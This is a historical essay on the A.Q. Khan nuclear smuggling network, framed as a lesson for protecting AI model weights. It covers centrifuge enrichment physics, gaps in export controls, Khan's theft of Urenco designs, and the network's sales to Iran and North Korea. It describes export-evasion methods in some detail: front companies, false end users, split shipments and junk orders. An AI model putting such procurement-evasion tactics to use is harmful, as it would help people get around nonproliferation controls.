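# The A.Q. Khan Network: How Nuclear Technology Passed from a State into Private Hands, and What It Implies for AI Model Weights

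## Uranium centrifuges, export controls and the meaning of denial

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s, used them to build a uranium enrichment plant for Pakistan, and later sold the technology to other governments. His laboratory at Kahuta, renamed Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) in 1981, enriched the uranium for Pakistan's bomb. Iran, Libya and, according to Khan's confession, North Korea bought from him between 1987 and 2003. He sold the technology with the help of colleagues at the laboratory and private engineers, brokers and workshop owners on several continents. Most writers call the whole group the A.Q. Khan network. It collapsed after October 2003, when the United States and its allies seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya aboard a German-owned ship, the BBC China. Khan confessed on Pakistani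 television in February 2004.

Governments had spent decades trying to stop nuclear technology from passing between states, but had prepared much less for a private seller. The case now interests people outside the nuclear field because artificial intelligence (AI) companies are trying to keep their model weights from getting out. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they contain its abilities. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

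### Why enriched uranium is the hard part

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atoms split when a neutron hits them and release enough new neutrons to keep the reaction going. The two kinds practical for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Making enough of either has been the largest obstacle to a bomb since Hiroshima, according to *Policy and Technical Issues Facing a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (Mian and von Hippel, 2015). *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) also ranks it as the most difficult step. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), written for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, divides the making of a weapon into five stages: producing the material, experimenting with it, drawing a design, building the device and testing it. Khan's network dealt mainly in the means of producing the material,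 but it also offered simple weapon designs.

Uranium ore is fairly common, but only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The two isotopes (variants of one element with different numbers of neutrons) behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by a tiny difference in weight. This process is called enrichment, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes it as the main barrier to producing weapon-usable uranium. Most power reactors need fuel with around 5 percent uranium-235. Weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent, and the physicist John Holdren uses 93 percent for his calculations in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026).

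A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound of uranium and fluorine, as a gas. Its inner cylinder, the rotor, turns at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. Molecules containing the heavier uranium-238 press slightly harder toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Pipes carry the richer gas to the next machine and the poorer gas back to the previous one.

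A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, because the isotopes are so close in weight. According to Wood and colleagues, it also holds only a few grams of gas, which flows through at milligrams a second. At higher pressure the gas would condense on the wall, and the rotor would lose its balance and crash. Engineers therefore link centrifuges into a cascade, in series to raise the level of enrichment and in parallel to raise the output. A plant that makes uranium for bombs needs many centrifuges in both arrangements.

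The measure of how much sorting a machine or a plant does is the separative work unit (SWU). It is a unit of neither energy nor weight, although its formula starts from kilograms. The physicist Paul Dirac assigned each batch of uranium a value per kilogram that depends only on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

The value is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as either isotope comes to dominate, so it measures how well the isotopes in a batch are separated. Separative work is the value times the mass for the product, plus the same quantity for the waste, minus the same quantity for the uranium that went in. Making one kilogram of uranium at 93 percent from natural uranium, with waste at 0.3 percent, takes 232 kilograms of feed and about 202 SWU by Holdren's figures. A kilogram of 5 percent reactor fuel takes 7.3 SWU.

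Most of the enrichment work lies at the bottom of the scale, where uranium-235 is scarce and a plant has to remove a great deal of uranium-238 to concentrate it. This has troubled arms controllers for decades. A plant that has already made reactor fuel and feeds it back in needs 19.7 kilograms of fuel and another 58 SWU for each kilogram of bomb material. Holdren calculates that 71 percent of the work was done before anyone did anything that looked military. The same kind of machine serves both peaceful and military uses. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make material for dozens of weapons a year.

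Khan's network sold Pakistan's first two types of centrifuge. The P-1 has an aluminium rotor. The P-2 has a rotor of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, so it can spin faster and enrich more uranium. Arms Control Wonk's *P3 and P4 Centrifuge Data* (2007) estimates that the P-1 produces roughly 1 to 3 separative work units (SWU) a year and the P-2 roughly 5. Output in service can be lower. Iran's IR-1, which descends from a design that Khan supplied, produces about 0.8 SWU a year in a cascade, according to Iran Watch's *Iran’s Centrifuges*. At that rate, a single machine would need about 250 years to produce one kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, and Holdren estimates that a fairly simple implosion bomb needs 25 kilograms. This is why Libya ordered thousands of machines.

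### The controls of the time

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five promised not to share weapons technology. All other parties promised to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a system known as safeguards. The treaty binds governments and places no duty directly on people or firms.

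Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its bomb programme therefore broke no treaty, as Breivik and Toft point out, and the IAEA had no formal right to inspect its nuclear installations. Pakistan has never let inspectors into its centrifuge plants. Mian and von Hippel note that the treaty does not require inspections of the recognised weapon states either, even of their civilian material, so the IAEA inspects there only by invitation. Inspections were therefore strictest in countries that had no weapons and had renounced them, and did not reach the laboratory that supplied the designs and many of the first parts.

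Where inspectors did have access, they worked mainly from what a state declared. Safeguards are meant to detect misuse early enough for other governments to respond, and to deter it through the risk of being caught. This works badly for centrifuge plants, which are hard to detect. Wood and colleagues compare a typical plant's power use per square metre to that of a food-service building, and so little gas escapes that instruments cannot pick it up from more than a few kilometres away. Libya shows how much a state could leave undeclared. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 8 July 1980* brought Libya under NPT safeguards on that date. More than 23 years later, on 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it had been developing undeclared nuclear capabilities (IAEA 2008).

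Export controls were meant to stop the equipment before inspectors had to look for it. The main instrument was the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a voluntary group of exporting countries that agree on lists of sensitive goods and license their export under national law. The gaps this left are a main theme of *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005), an early attempt to map the network's suppliers. Malaysia was outside the group, and a factory there made about 15 percent of the components meant for Libya, apparently without its owners understanding what they were for. South Africa and Turkey were members but enforced the rules poorly. Their membership helped the network, because a company in a member country could import from other members with almost no check on where the goods would end up. Most of Libya's equipment passed through Dubai's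 free zone, which had few meaningful controls.

The control lists left gaps, because nearly all the main components of a centrifuge have civilian uses and an item that fell just short of a listed specification might need no licence. Many countries, including the United States, already had a "catch-all" rule that let officials refuse an unlisted export if they suspected a weapons purpose. The NSG did not agree that every member should have one until May 2004, after Khan's confession. At that time, NSG members told each other which exports they had refused but not which they had approved, and the IAEA was not routinely told about either. That made it hard for anyone to work out what a given buyer was collecting.

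Better export control lists might not have been enough. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued against relying on control over technology to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that he had studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. More than a dozen states had developed centrifuges independently. He concluded that the technical barrier eroded in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing caught up with what had once been state of the art. Running a research and development programme is still difficult, and he named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions.

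Albright and Hinderstein, by contrast, thought it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network's help. Kemp's argument nonetheless makes the network look more important in Libya's case, because a government that cannot organise years of engineering has the most to gain from a seller of finished machines, manuals and technical support. Controls that a capable state could get around in time may still have done much to hold back a weak one, until Khan offered to do the engineering.

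### Where denial can fail

Denial means preventing an actor from acquiring a capability by controlling the materials, equipment, designs or knowledge required for it. In the Khan case, denial failed in three separate handovers, each of which calls for a different defence.

A sensitive item can pass from a legitimate holder to an insider. The holder is a state, company or contractor that has the item in its own right or with the owner's consent, and an insider is someone whose job gives authorised access to it. Khan was an insider twice, at a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and later as head of KRL. The holder is responsible for guarding against insiders through vetting, divided access and supervision.

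Nuclear technology passed from the insider to private intermediaries, the people and firms that move goods, designs, money or access between a holder and a final user. Some of Khan's intermediaries were suppliers who had helped him buy for Pakistan. To act against intermediaries, a government needs export law, criminal law and the will to prosecute. Until the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004, no general obligation required all UN members to criminalise private proliferation or maintain effective export controls.

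The NPT, IAEA inspections and the interception of cargoes apply to the transfer of technology from intermediaries to a final user, and governments had put much of their diplomatic effort into this stage.

The confirmed final users were states. Iran and Libya have admitted dealing with the network. North Korea denies buying enrichment technology, but Khan confessed to selling it, and Albright and Hinderstein judged that there was strong evidence it had received at least designs, a few sample machines and lists of suppliers. They also reported suspicions, based partly on Khan's travels to Afghanistan, that members of the network had helped al-Qaeda obtain nuclear secrets before the Taliban fell in 2001. No transfer to a terrorist group has come to light.

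Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, gives reason to doubt that denial to non-state actors, meaning people and organisations that act for no government, had held. He called the affair the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever, because for the first time all the essentials for a weapon lay outside state oversight: the supplier networks, the material, the enrichment technology and the warhead designs. The people who held them were themselves non-state actors. Their choice to sell to governments reflects their customers and prices, and is very little evidence that anybody could have stopped them from selling to someone else.

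Clary's judgment relies on his view that Khan was largely a rogue actor, which others dispute. But even if Pakistani officials knew more than they admitted, Pakistan did not effectively supervise the businessmen in Europe, Dubai and South Africa who had centrifuge drawings.

MacCalman (2016) wrote in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network* that the network's exposure confirmed a non-state actor could procure and sell a turnkey weapons programme. The network did sell one to Libya, but Libya never received a working plant, and the South African workshop failed to make the steel rotors for the P-2. Clary's keys include "material", but the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, did not list weapon-grade uranium among the things Khan sold. Its list consisted of blueprints, components, complete centrifuges, UF6 and, by some accounts, a weapon design. A private owner of the whole collection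 would still have had to assemble a cascade and keep it running. Breivik and Toft agree that states can no longer control the information, but they thought that acquiring enough hardware without detection remained slow and expensive.

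## 1972–1987: stolen designs and a purchasing network for Pakistan

Khan acquired the information first, then the hardware. In May 1972 he started work as a metallurgist at FDO, a private engineering laboratory in Amsterdam. FDO was a contractor to Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco, a consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up in 1971 to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges for power reactors. UCN's plant was at Almelo, near the German border.

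### What Khan could see at FDO

Urenco's rules should have kept Khan out, because a citizen of a fourth country needed permission from a committee of the three governments to work with the kind of classified material that FDO handled every day. In *Peddling Peril*, Albright used a secret 1979 Dutch government report to show how FDO avoided asking for that permission. The head of FDO's metallurgy department had studied with Khan at Delft and wanted to hire him. FDO told the authorities that Khan would do only metallurgical research, and that its experts "estimated" he would see nothing secret enough to require the committee's approval. His supporters added that he meant to settle in the West for good, and nobody checked later whether he had applied for citizenship. The BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, found nothing suspicious in his background. The Ministry of Economic Affairs cleared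 him for low-level Dutch information but nothing British or German.

Khan's limited clearance did little to restrict his access. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he visited the Almelo plant within a week of starting work, with his employer's consent but without official clearance. His colleagues liked him and came to regard him as the materials expert for the whole project. In late 1974 UCN needed someone to translate German centrifuge documents, and Khan knew both German and Dutch. He spent 16 days unsupervised with the designs of the German G-1 and G-2 centrifuges in a temporary building at Almelo known as the "brain box".

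He also took packets of classified drawings home. When FDO needed some manufacturing reports translated into English, he offered his wife, who had no security clearance, as translator, and the company let him take the reports out of the building.

Albright concludes that Khan obtained detailed designs of two Dutch centrifuges, the SNOR and the CNOR, and of the German G-2, which became Pakistan's P-2. Laufer traces Pakistan's P-1 to the German G-1, but the evidence for a Dutch origin is better. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) recount in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that IAEA inspectors recognised a modified Dutch design when they first saw Iran's copies of the P-1 in 2003.

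The Dutch government long maintained that Khan had taken only outdated technology. In January 2005 the radio programme VPRO Argos challenged this in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), using the secret 1979 report. The investigators had written only that Khan "could" have seen drawings of the 4-M, then the most modern Dutch centrifuge. But a handwritten annex listed his assignments on it, which included translating reports and researching how to weld the pipes between centrifuges. So he certainly worked on the 4-M, though it is less clear how much of the design he took. The government released the annexes that December (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2005).

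Khan traced his motives to India's first nuclear test, in May 1974. That September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his help, and he met Bhutto in Karachi over the Christmas holiday. The Dutch investigators thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him, but Urenco officials suspected that it had recruited him soon after he joined FDO. One piece of evidence for an early start comes from a UCN employee who toured suppliers in Germany and Switzerland in 1974 and found that Khan had already been making inquiries there. The employee assumed that FDO had its own centrifuge project. If Khan did volunteer only after the Indian test, the BVD had nothing to find when it checked him in 1972.

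### The warnings

Bhutto approved a secret centrifuge programme in early 1975 under the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. S.A. Butt, an official at the Pakistani embassy in Brussels, ran its purchasing in Europe, and Khan reportedly supplied him with designs and names of firms while still on FDO's payroll. The purchasing soon drew suspicion. In August 1975 Butt, claiming to work for a Belgian nuclear company, telephoned the American-owned company Emerson about frequency converters, which hold a centrifuge motor at an exact speed. Emerson knew that a Dutch firm had developed this type of converter specially for Urenco, and its inquiries reached UCN. That autumn the embassy ordered equipment from a French firm, whose staff could match it to a particular UCN report, and UCN connected the order to Khan. In October UCN officials overheard him questioning Urenco's suppliers at a nuclear trade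 fair in Basel.

Khan's colleague Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, also tried to raise the alarm. He later told officials that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house. The Dutch interior ministry's inquiry, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), accepts as fact that Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company that year. He called anonymously, spoke to a director's secretary and reported his suspicions about a foreign colleague. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan.

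By the autumn of 1975 officials had told the economics minister, Ruud Lubbers, that they believed Khan was a spy. Lubbers decided against an immediate arrest. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work and the BVD followed him. But he had noticed the attention and became careful, and the agents found no clear evidence of espionage. Lubbers later admitted that he "did not think about proliferation at that very moment". According to Albright, Lubbers saw Khan as a commercial threat who might pass Urenco's secrets to American or Japanese competitors. On 15 December Khan flew to Pakistan with his family, supposedly on holiday. He had copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. He resigned by letter in January 1976, and FDO sent him a warm testimonial.

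In 2005 Lubbers gave a different explanation, telling Japanese television that Washington had asked the Dutch to pass on what they knew but take no action, so that American intelligence could follow Khan. Expatica reported a milder version the same year, in which American officials had only suggested that blocking Khan's access to Urenco would be enough. The CIA's station chief in the Netherlands in 1975 categorically denied the story, telling Albright that he had never heard Khan's name at the time and lacked the staff to follow him anyway. Lubbers was defending his own decision thirty years later, and his account is hard to reconcile with his admission that he had not been thinking about proliferation. An American request is more plausible in the 1980s, when the CIA was certainly watching Khan.

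After Khan left, the Dutch government did not investigate what he had taken and did not tell Britain or Germany, although its treaty with them required it to. Hansard (1980) records the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asking Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had kept this from Britain for four years. She would not discuss the findings of the Dutch inquiry.

In September 1976, Veerman repeated his suspicions in detail to the parent company's directors and a BVD officer. In 1977 he showed FDO a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret items. He later told the BVD that a director had urged him to burn the letter because it could endanger the company if the police found it. FDO dismissed him in 1978, citing a shortage of work. The Dutch authority for whistleblowers concluded that his reports had probably contributed to his dismissal, and recognised him as a whistleblower in 2020.

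### The Dutch conviction

The government published a shortened version of the 1979 report in February 1980. According to the excerpts in Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, the working group could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, but found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and had saved considerable time. The published text did not mention the 4-M.

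Prosecutors opened a case in 1981. On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence of taking classified information and sentenced him to four years. On 28 March 1985 the appeal court declared the original summons void and overturned the conviction, without deciding whether he had stolen anything. Prosecutors could have issued a new summons, but they had little prospect of serving it in Pakistan or of recovering the documents he had taken there, and they dropped the case. The Rijksarchiefinspectie's *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005) dates that decision to August 1985, while Kernenergie in Nederland dates it to June 1986. The Dutch government barred Khan from the Netherlands but gave him permission to visit on humanitarian grounds at least three times.

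Two of the judges asked to see the case file in 2004, but the court's archivist could not find it. The Rijksarchiefinspectie, the state archives inspectorate, found only the two judgments. It could not determine whether someone had destroyed, borrowed or lost the file. The inspectors had often found similar gaps in court archives, so the loss is weak evidence of a cover-up.

### How Pakistan bought a centrifuge plant

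After Khan quarrelled with the Atomic Energy Commission, Bhutto gave him his own laboratory in July 1976, later named KRL. It first enriched uranium in April 1978, and it could move that fast because it bought nearly everything it needed. Pakistan had neither the special metals nor the machinists to make centrifuge parts, and Khan later wrote that trying to make them at home would have ended the project early. He recalled that European sellers "literally begged us to buy their equipment" (quoted in Clary 2004, *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*).

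The best-documented supplier is Henk Slebos, a Dutch metallurgist who had studied with Khan at Delft and worked for another UCN contractor until 1976. By his own testimony, he supplied Khan's project regularly from 1977. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007) reconstructs his dealings from court records and declassified government papers. Those dealings involved most of the methods that Pakistan's buyers used.

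The buyers started with firms that already worked for Urenco. Shortly before leaving the Netherlands, Khan had asked the Dutch company VDT about maraging steel tubes, the raw material for bellows. Bellows are flexible sections that stop a long rotor from breaking as it gathers speed. VDT designed the tubes using originally classified UCN information and shipped 6,200 of them to Pakistan between November 1976 and September 1979.

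VDT's tubes were unfinished, which made them easier to export. To become bellows, they still needed a groove pressed into their walls. Slebos first asked his former employer to do this, but the employer refused and warned UCN's security staff. He then found a French firm, also a Urenco contractor, to do it, and two UCN employees happened to see the tubes there in February 1979. Prosecutors took VDT to court in 1984. Its managers had believed that the tubes were for centrifuges, but the law required proof that someone had developed them specially for that purpose, and the court acquitted the company. The Ministry of Economic Affairs had known about the deal from the start.

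Other parts fell below the thresholds of the control lists. In 1985 Slebos ordered 10,000 chrome-steel balls, which he described as bicycle balls. They were four millimetres across, the size that UCN used in its centrifuges. In early 1986 the ministry proposed adding such balls to the list of controlled goods, but for unknown reasons they did not appear in the next revision.

Front companies hid the buyer's identity. In 1981 Philips sold equipment worth 800,000 guilders to OPAK Intertrade, a Swiss company that was little more than a post box. Slebos had set it up through a tax adviser in Zurich. OPAK resold the goods to PAK Chemical in Islamabad, a cover for Khan's project. Later that year the adviser added a shell company in London to further conceal the sales. Slebos earned both a commission from Philips and OPAK's profit.

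When sellers or officials asked who the final user was, the buyers named a harmless one. If one country still refused a licence, they could buy from another that checked exports less strictly. Slebos ordered a Japanese lathe, supposedly for the Punjab Fertilizer Company, but Dutch officials suspected that the company was buying for the nuclear programme and refused a licence. According to Slebos's lawyers, Punjab Fertilizer then bought two identical lathes directly from Japan without any difficulty.

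Slebos also split shipments and sent them by indirect routes. In 1983 he tried to export an American oscilloscope that needed a licence. On the advice of a Pakistani general, he addressed the main unit to a company in Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, and sent the accessories straight to Pakistan with another shipper. Customs caught the main unit at Schiphol airport. In larger purchases, Pakistani buyers hid the few items they needed in long orders of ordinary goods, sometimes called junk orders, so inspectors were less likely to notice them.

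The Dutch were most successful when they warned companies privately. In 1981 Slebos asked an Austrian steelmaker for a thick high-pressure cylinder and two steel half-spheres. These looked like bomb parts, and the request alarmed the Dutch cabinet. The Austrian firm refused the order, and officials warned off two Dutch firms he had also approached. The newspaper NRC Handelsblad reported that the half-spheres reached Pakistan anyway, through Slebos's Turkish associate Günes Cire. Prosecution was even less effective. Slebos kept exporting after an official warning in 1980 because he needed the money and expected a fine at worst. In the oscilloscope case an appeal court gave him a six-month suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders.

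### The suppliers who stayed

Several of the people who later sold centrifuges to Libya started as suppliers to Pakistan. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who specialised in vacuum valves, was dealing with Khan's programme by around 1980. Centrifuge rotors spin in a vacuum, and fast-closing valves protect the rest of a cascade when one machine fails. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, entered the business at about the same time as Tinner, through his employer, the vacuum-equipment maker Leybold-Heraeus. Peter Griffin, a British engineer, began selling machine tools and other industrial goods to Pakistan in the late 1970s, and has maintained that his trade was legal.

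Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer living in South Africa, knew Lerch through the company he ran there, which also dealt in vacuum equipment. He did his main work for the network around 2000, on the Libyan order. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, met Khan in the mid-1980s while trying to sell air-conditioning equipment to KRL. He began as an ordinary trader and became what Laufer calls Khan's chief lieutenant.

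By the mid-1980s these men knew which workshop could make a part, how to describe it on a form and which port would let it through. No export control list covered that knowledge, and they could use it for any customer.

### What Western governments put first

American officials learned of Khan's centrifuge project in 1978, just after they had persuaded France to cancel the sale of a plant that would have given Pakistan plutonium. The United States cut off economic and military aid in April 1979. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as the route for arms to the Afghan resistance. Laufer judges that the invasion ruled out any meaningful sanctions, and that Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 confirmed the policy. Congress approved a six-year aid package of $3.2 billion in 1981. From 1985 the Pressler Amendment required the president to certify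 each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H.W. Bush did so until Bush declined in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan.

American intelligence also had a reason to leave Khan alone, since watching him revealed his suppliers. Albright blames the CIA for letting him operate in the 1980s and 1990s to learn more. Lubbers, the Dutch prime minister from 1982, said the Americans asked the Dutch again in 1986 not to act. But Richard Barlow, who analysed Pakistan's programme for the CIA from the mid-1980s, remembered that American diplomats constantly raised Slebos with the Dutch, who did nothing. Both men may be right, because diplomats could press for arrests while an intelligence service preferred to keep watching.

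The Dutch also had reasons for doing little. FDO's sales manager travelled to Pakistan three times between 1976 and 1979 to sell equipment to Khan's programme, and briefed the BVD before and after each trip. In 1982 Dutch authorities considered prosecuting Slebos over a shipment of depleted uranium, but charged only the dealer who had reported it to Israeli intelligence. A note in the file stressed the need to avoid publicity. Slijper argues that the authorities took no action against Philips because a case against such a famous company would have embarrassed the country further. No organised group in The Hague or Washington opposed stopping Khan, but officials in both capitals usually had other interests they considered more urgent.

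### From buying to selling

By the mid-1980s, Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon and was changing its centrifuge design. Western officials told the trade journal *NuclearFuel* that by around 1985 it had given up the Dutch design behind the P-1 in favour of the G-2 type (Arms Control Wonk, 2006). That left KRL with P-1 parts it no longer wanted. The P-1 was poor by KRL's newer standards, but a country with no centrifuges could skip years of research by copying it. Khan had also acquired blueprints of a Chinese bomb in the early 1980s.

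Laufer reports that in the mid-1980s Khan began to order twice as many components as Pakistan required, while Clary puts the change later in the decade. Neither could document the orders. KRL also had a reason to place large orders that had nothing to do with exports. It had rushed its first cascades into service, and within five years so many machines had crashed that it needed replacements in bulk. An intelligence analyst counting shipments could easily have assumed that parts meant for resale were spares. According to Laufer, Western intelligence services missed the change completely.

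The suppliers wanted new customers because Pakistan, once its plant was running, would still need spare parts but had less reason to place the large orders that had made the trade profitable. Albright and Hinderstein list the motives for exporting as profit and extra business for these collaborators, and Khan's resentment of Western control over nuclear technology. The suppliers could work for a new buyer through the same companies in Dubai and Europe. Khan's authority at KRL gave him access to the goods, and officials in Islamabad rarely questioned what he did with them.

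In 1987 KRL's scientists began to publish technical papers on centrifuges, some with Khan as co-author. The papers described how to build centrifuges from maraging steel and, in 1991, how to etch the grooves that carry lubricant in the bottom bearing, details that Western governments classified. Albright and Hinderstein suggest that the papers may have served as advertisements. They are unlikely to have prompted the first sale, since Iran was already negotiating with the network in 1987, but any other government having trouble with centrifuges could learn from them where to find people who had solved the same problems.

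## 1987–2002: sales to Iran and North Korea, and offers to other states

Iran tried to buy nuclear technology openly before it turned to Khan. Its Atomic Energy Organization (AEOI) had signed contracts worth about $10 billion with Western suppliers, but these came to nothing after the 1979 revolution. In the mid-1980s it failed to get help with reactors from Argentina, China, India, the Soviet Union and several European countries. Iranian officials told the IAEA that they then decided to buy enrichment technology on the black market. A shortage of reactors does not explain why Iran had to enrich uranium in secret. The IAEA declined to say what the programme was originally for.

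This account comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007), which along with two earlier reports is the best evidence of what the network sold to Iran. Inspectors questioned Iranian officials and some of the sellers, read the surviving papers and took samples from the equipment. But Iran chose which papers to show, and it had lied before. In early 2003 it said it had started work only in 1997, using open literature and computer models, an account that the IAEA's centrifuge experts judged impossible. When the IAEA calls an Iranian statement "consistent" with its findings, it means only that it has found nothing to contradict the statement.

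### Iran's first purchase

Talks may have started well before the first sale. B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's associate in Dubai, told Malaysian police that a German engineer, Heinz Mebus, had taken part in talks between Khan and Iran about centrifuge designs in 1984 or 1985, according to a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). Iran said its centrifuge work began in 1985 with a search of the technical literature. In February 1987 the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) wrote to the prime minister about the plan to acquire centrifuges, and the prime minister endorsed it on 5 March.

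According to the BBC journalist Gordon Corera in *The nuclear shopping-mall*, the two sides made their deal that year in a Dubai hotel room, where Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs. Tahir also spoke of about $3 million, but he said Iran had paid it for two containers of used centrifuges in 1994 or 1995, in cash delivered in two briefcases. Iran may have paid similar sums twice, or someone may have linked one payment to the wrong deal. The IAEA did not confirm either figure.

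In January 2005 Iran showed inspectors a handwritten page describing the network's 1987 offer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) lists its contents, which included a disassembled sample centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines, workshop equipment, and the means to convert uranium into metal and cast it. Inspectors never found out who wrote the page. Iran said that it had received only drawings and some parts of one or two centrifuges from the network, and had bought several other items on the list directly from other suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation* recounts that in March 2005 the American ambassador to the IAEA cited press reports that the offer was meant as the first of many "phases" of cooperation.

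Iran later disclosed more of the papers it had received. They contained detailed drawings of the P-1, instructions for making and assembling its parts, and layouts for six cascades of 168 machines each. Fifteen pages described how to turn UF6 into uranium metal and cast it into hemispheres, a shape used in bomb cores. Iran maintained that the network had added these pages without being asked. The IAEA saw no sign that Iran had tried the procedure, but the pages show that someone in the network was already willing to share weapons information in 1987.

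Iran did little with its purchase at first. It said that only three researchers worked on centrifuges between 1987 and 1993, and that they did not ask the network for help with technical problems. The IAEA found this "not inconsistent" with what it had learned from the sellers and from records of Iran's purchases.

### Parts for 500 centrifuges

Iran and the network disagreed about who reopened the trade in 1993. Iranian officials said the network approached an Iranian company on its own initiative, and the AEOI then accepted the offer. Members of the network gave different accounts, and the IAEA could not settle the matter.

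Iran received parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges and a second, apparently duplicate, set of drawings. A former official of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran told inspectors that the parts came in two shipments, in March 1994 and July 1996, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). But shipping documents that Iran provided in 2005 put the deliveries in 1994 and 1995. From interviews with Libyan officials and the sellers, the IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the items, which the network apparently then diverted to Iran.

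Albright and Hinderstein describe the machines as partly retired from Pakistan's own programme and partly made under contract. Physical evidence supports the claim that some came from Pakistan's programme. Inspectors took about 300 samples at places where Iran had made, handled or stored centrifuge parts, and found particles of uranium enriched to about 36 percent, 54 percent and as much as 70 percent. Iran said that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 percent and that the particles came from contamination on imported parts. Inspectors would expect to find such particles on parts that had already run in a plant that made highly enriched uranium.

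The particles only partly matched Iran's explanation. The parts Iran had made itself carried mostly low-enriched uranium, as would be expected if the explanation were true, while the imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. But some of the highly enriched particles did not appear to come from the country that had supplied most of the parts. The Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure* cited diplomats who said Pakistan had at first refused to provide samples for comparison. By November 2004 the IAEA judged that the evidence, on balance, tended to support Iran's explanation for much of the contamination, though it had not yet ruled out secret enrichment or other sources.

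Even in good order, 500 P-1s would have made only a small enrichment plant. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that this many machines could produce about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium a year. At the lower output of Iran's own version, they would produce about two kilograms a year, less than a tenth of what a simple bomb needs.

The parts were of poor quality, and in 1997 the network had to replace a batch of bellows. Iran said it held 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999, and that those from 1996 on dealt with bad components and questions about how to run the machines. To make up for the bad parts, the network gave Iran a full set of general P-2 drawings at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. Key members of the network confirmed this to the IAEA.

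Iran omitted the P-2 drawings from its October 2003 declaration, which it had presented as a full account, and acknowledged having them only in January 2004, after inspectors asked. Diplomats told the *Los Angeles Times* that inspectors had found the design by comparing Iran's purchases with Libya's ("Secret Iran Nuclear Plan Discovered"). As late as 2005, Iran maintained that it had never discussed the P-2 with the network between 1996 and 1999, which is hard to reconcile with its later statement that it received the drawings in 1996.

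Iran also said that it did nothing with the P-2 drawings until 2002. The IAEA doubted this in 2004 because the private contractor hired for the work had modified the design remarkably quickly for someone who had only just seen it. In 2007, the agency still had no credible purchasing records showing that Iran had acquired P-2 machines or parts between receiving the drawings and 2002. Corera reports that some members of the network claim to have supplied P-2 machines as well, which Iran denies.

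### North Korea

No inspectors have examined the centrifuges that Khan is supposed to have sent to North Korea. A week after Khan's confession, President George W. Bush said that the network had provided Iran, Libya and North Korea with designs for older and more advanced centrifuges, with components and, "in some cases, with complete centrifuges" (Kerr 2004, *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology*). Bush was describing the three customers together, so his words do not establish which items went to North Korea.

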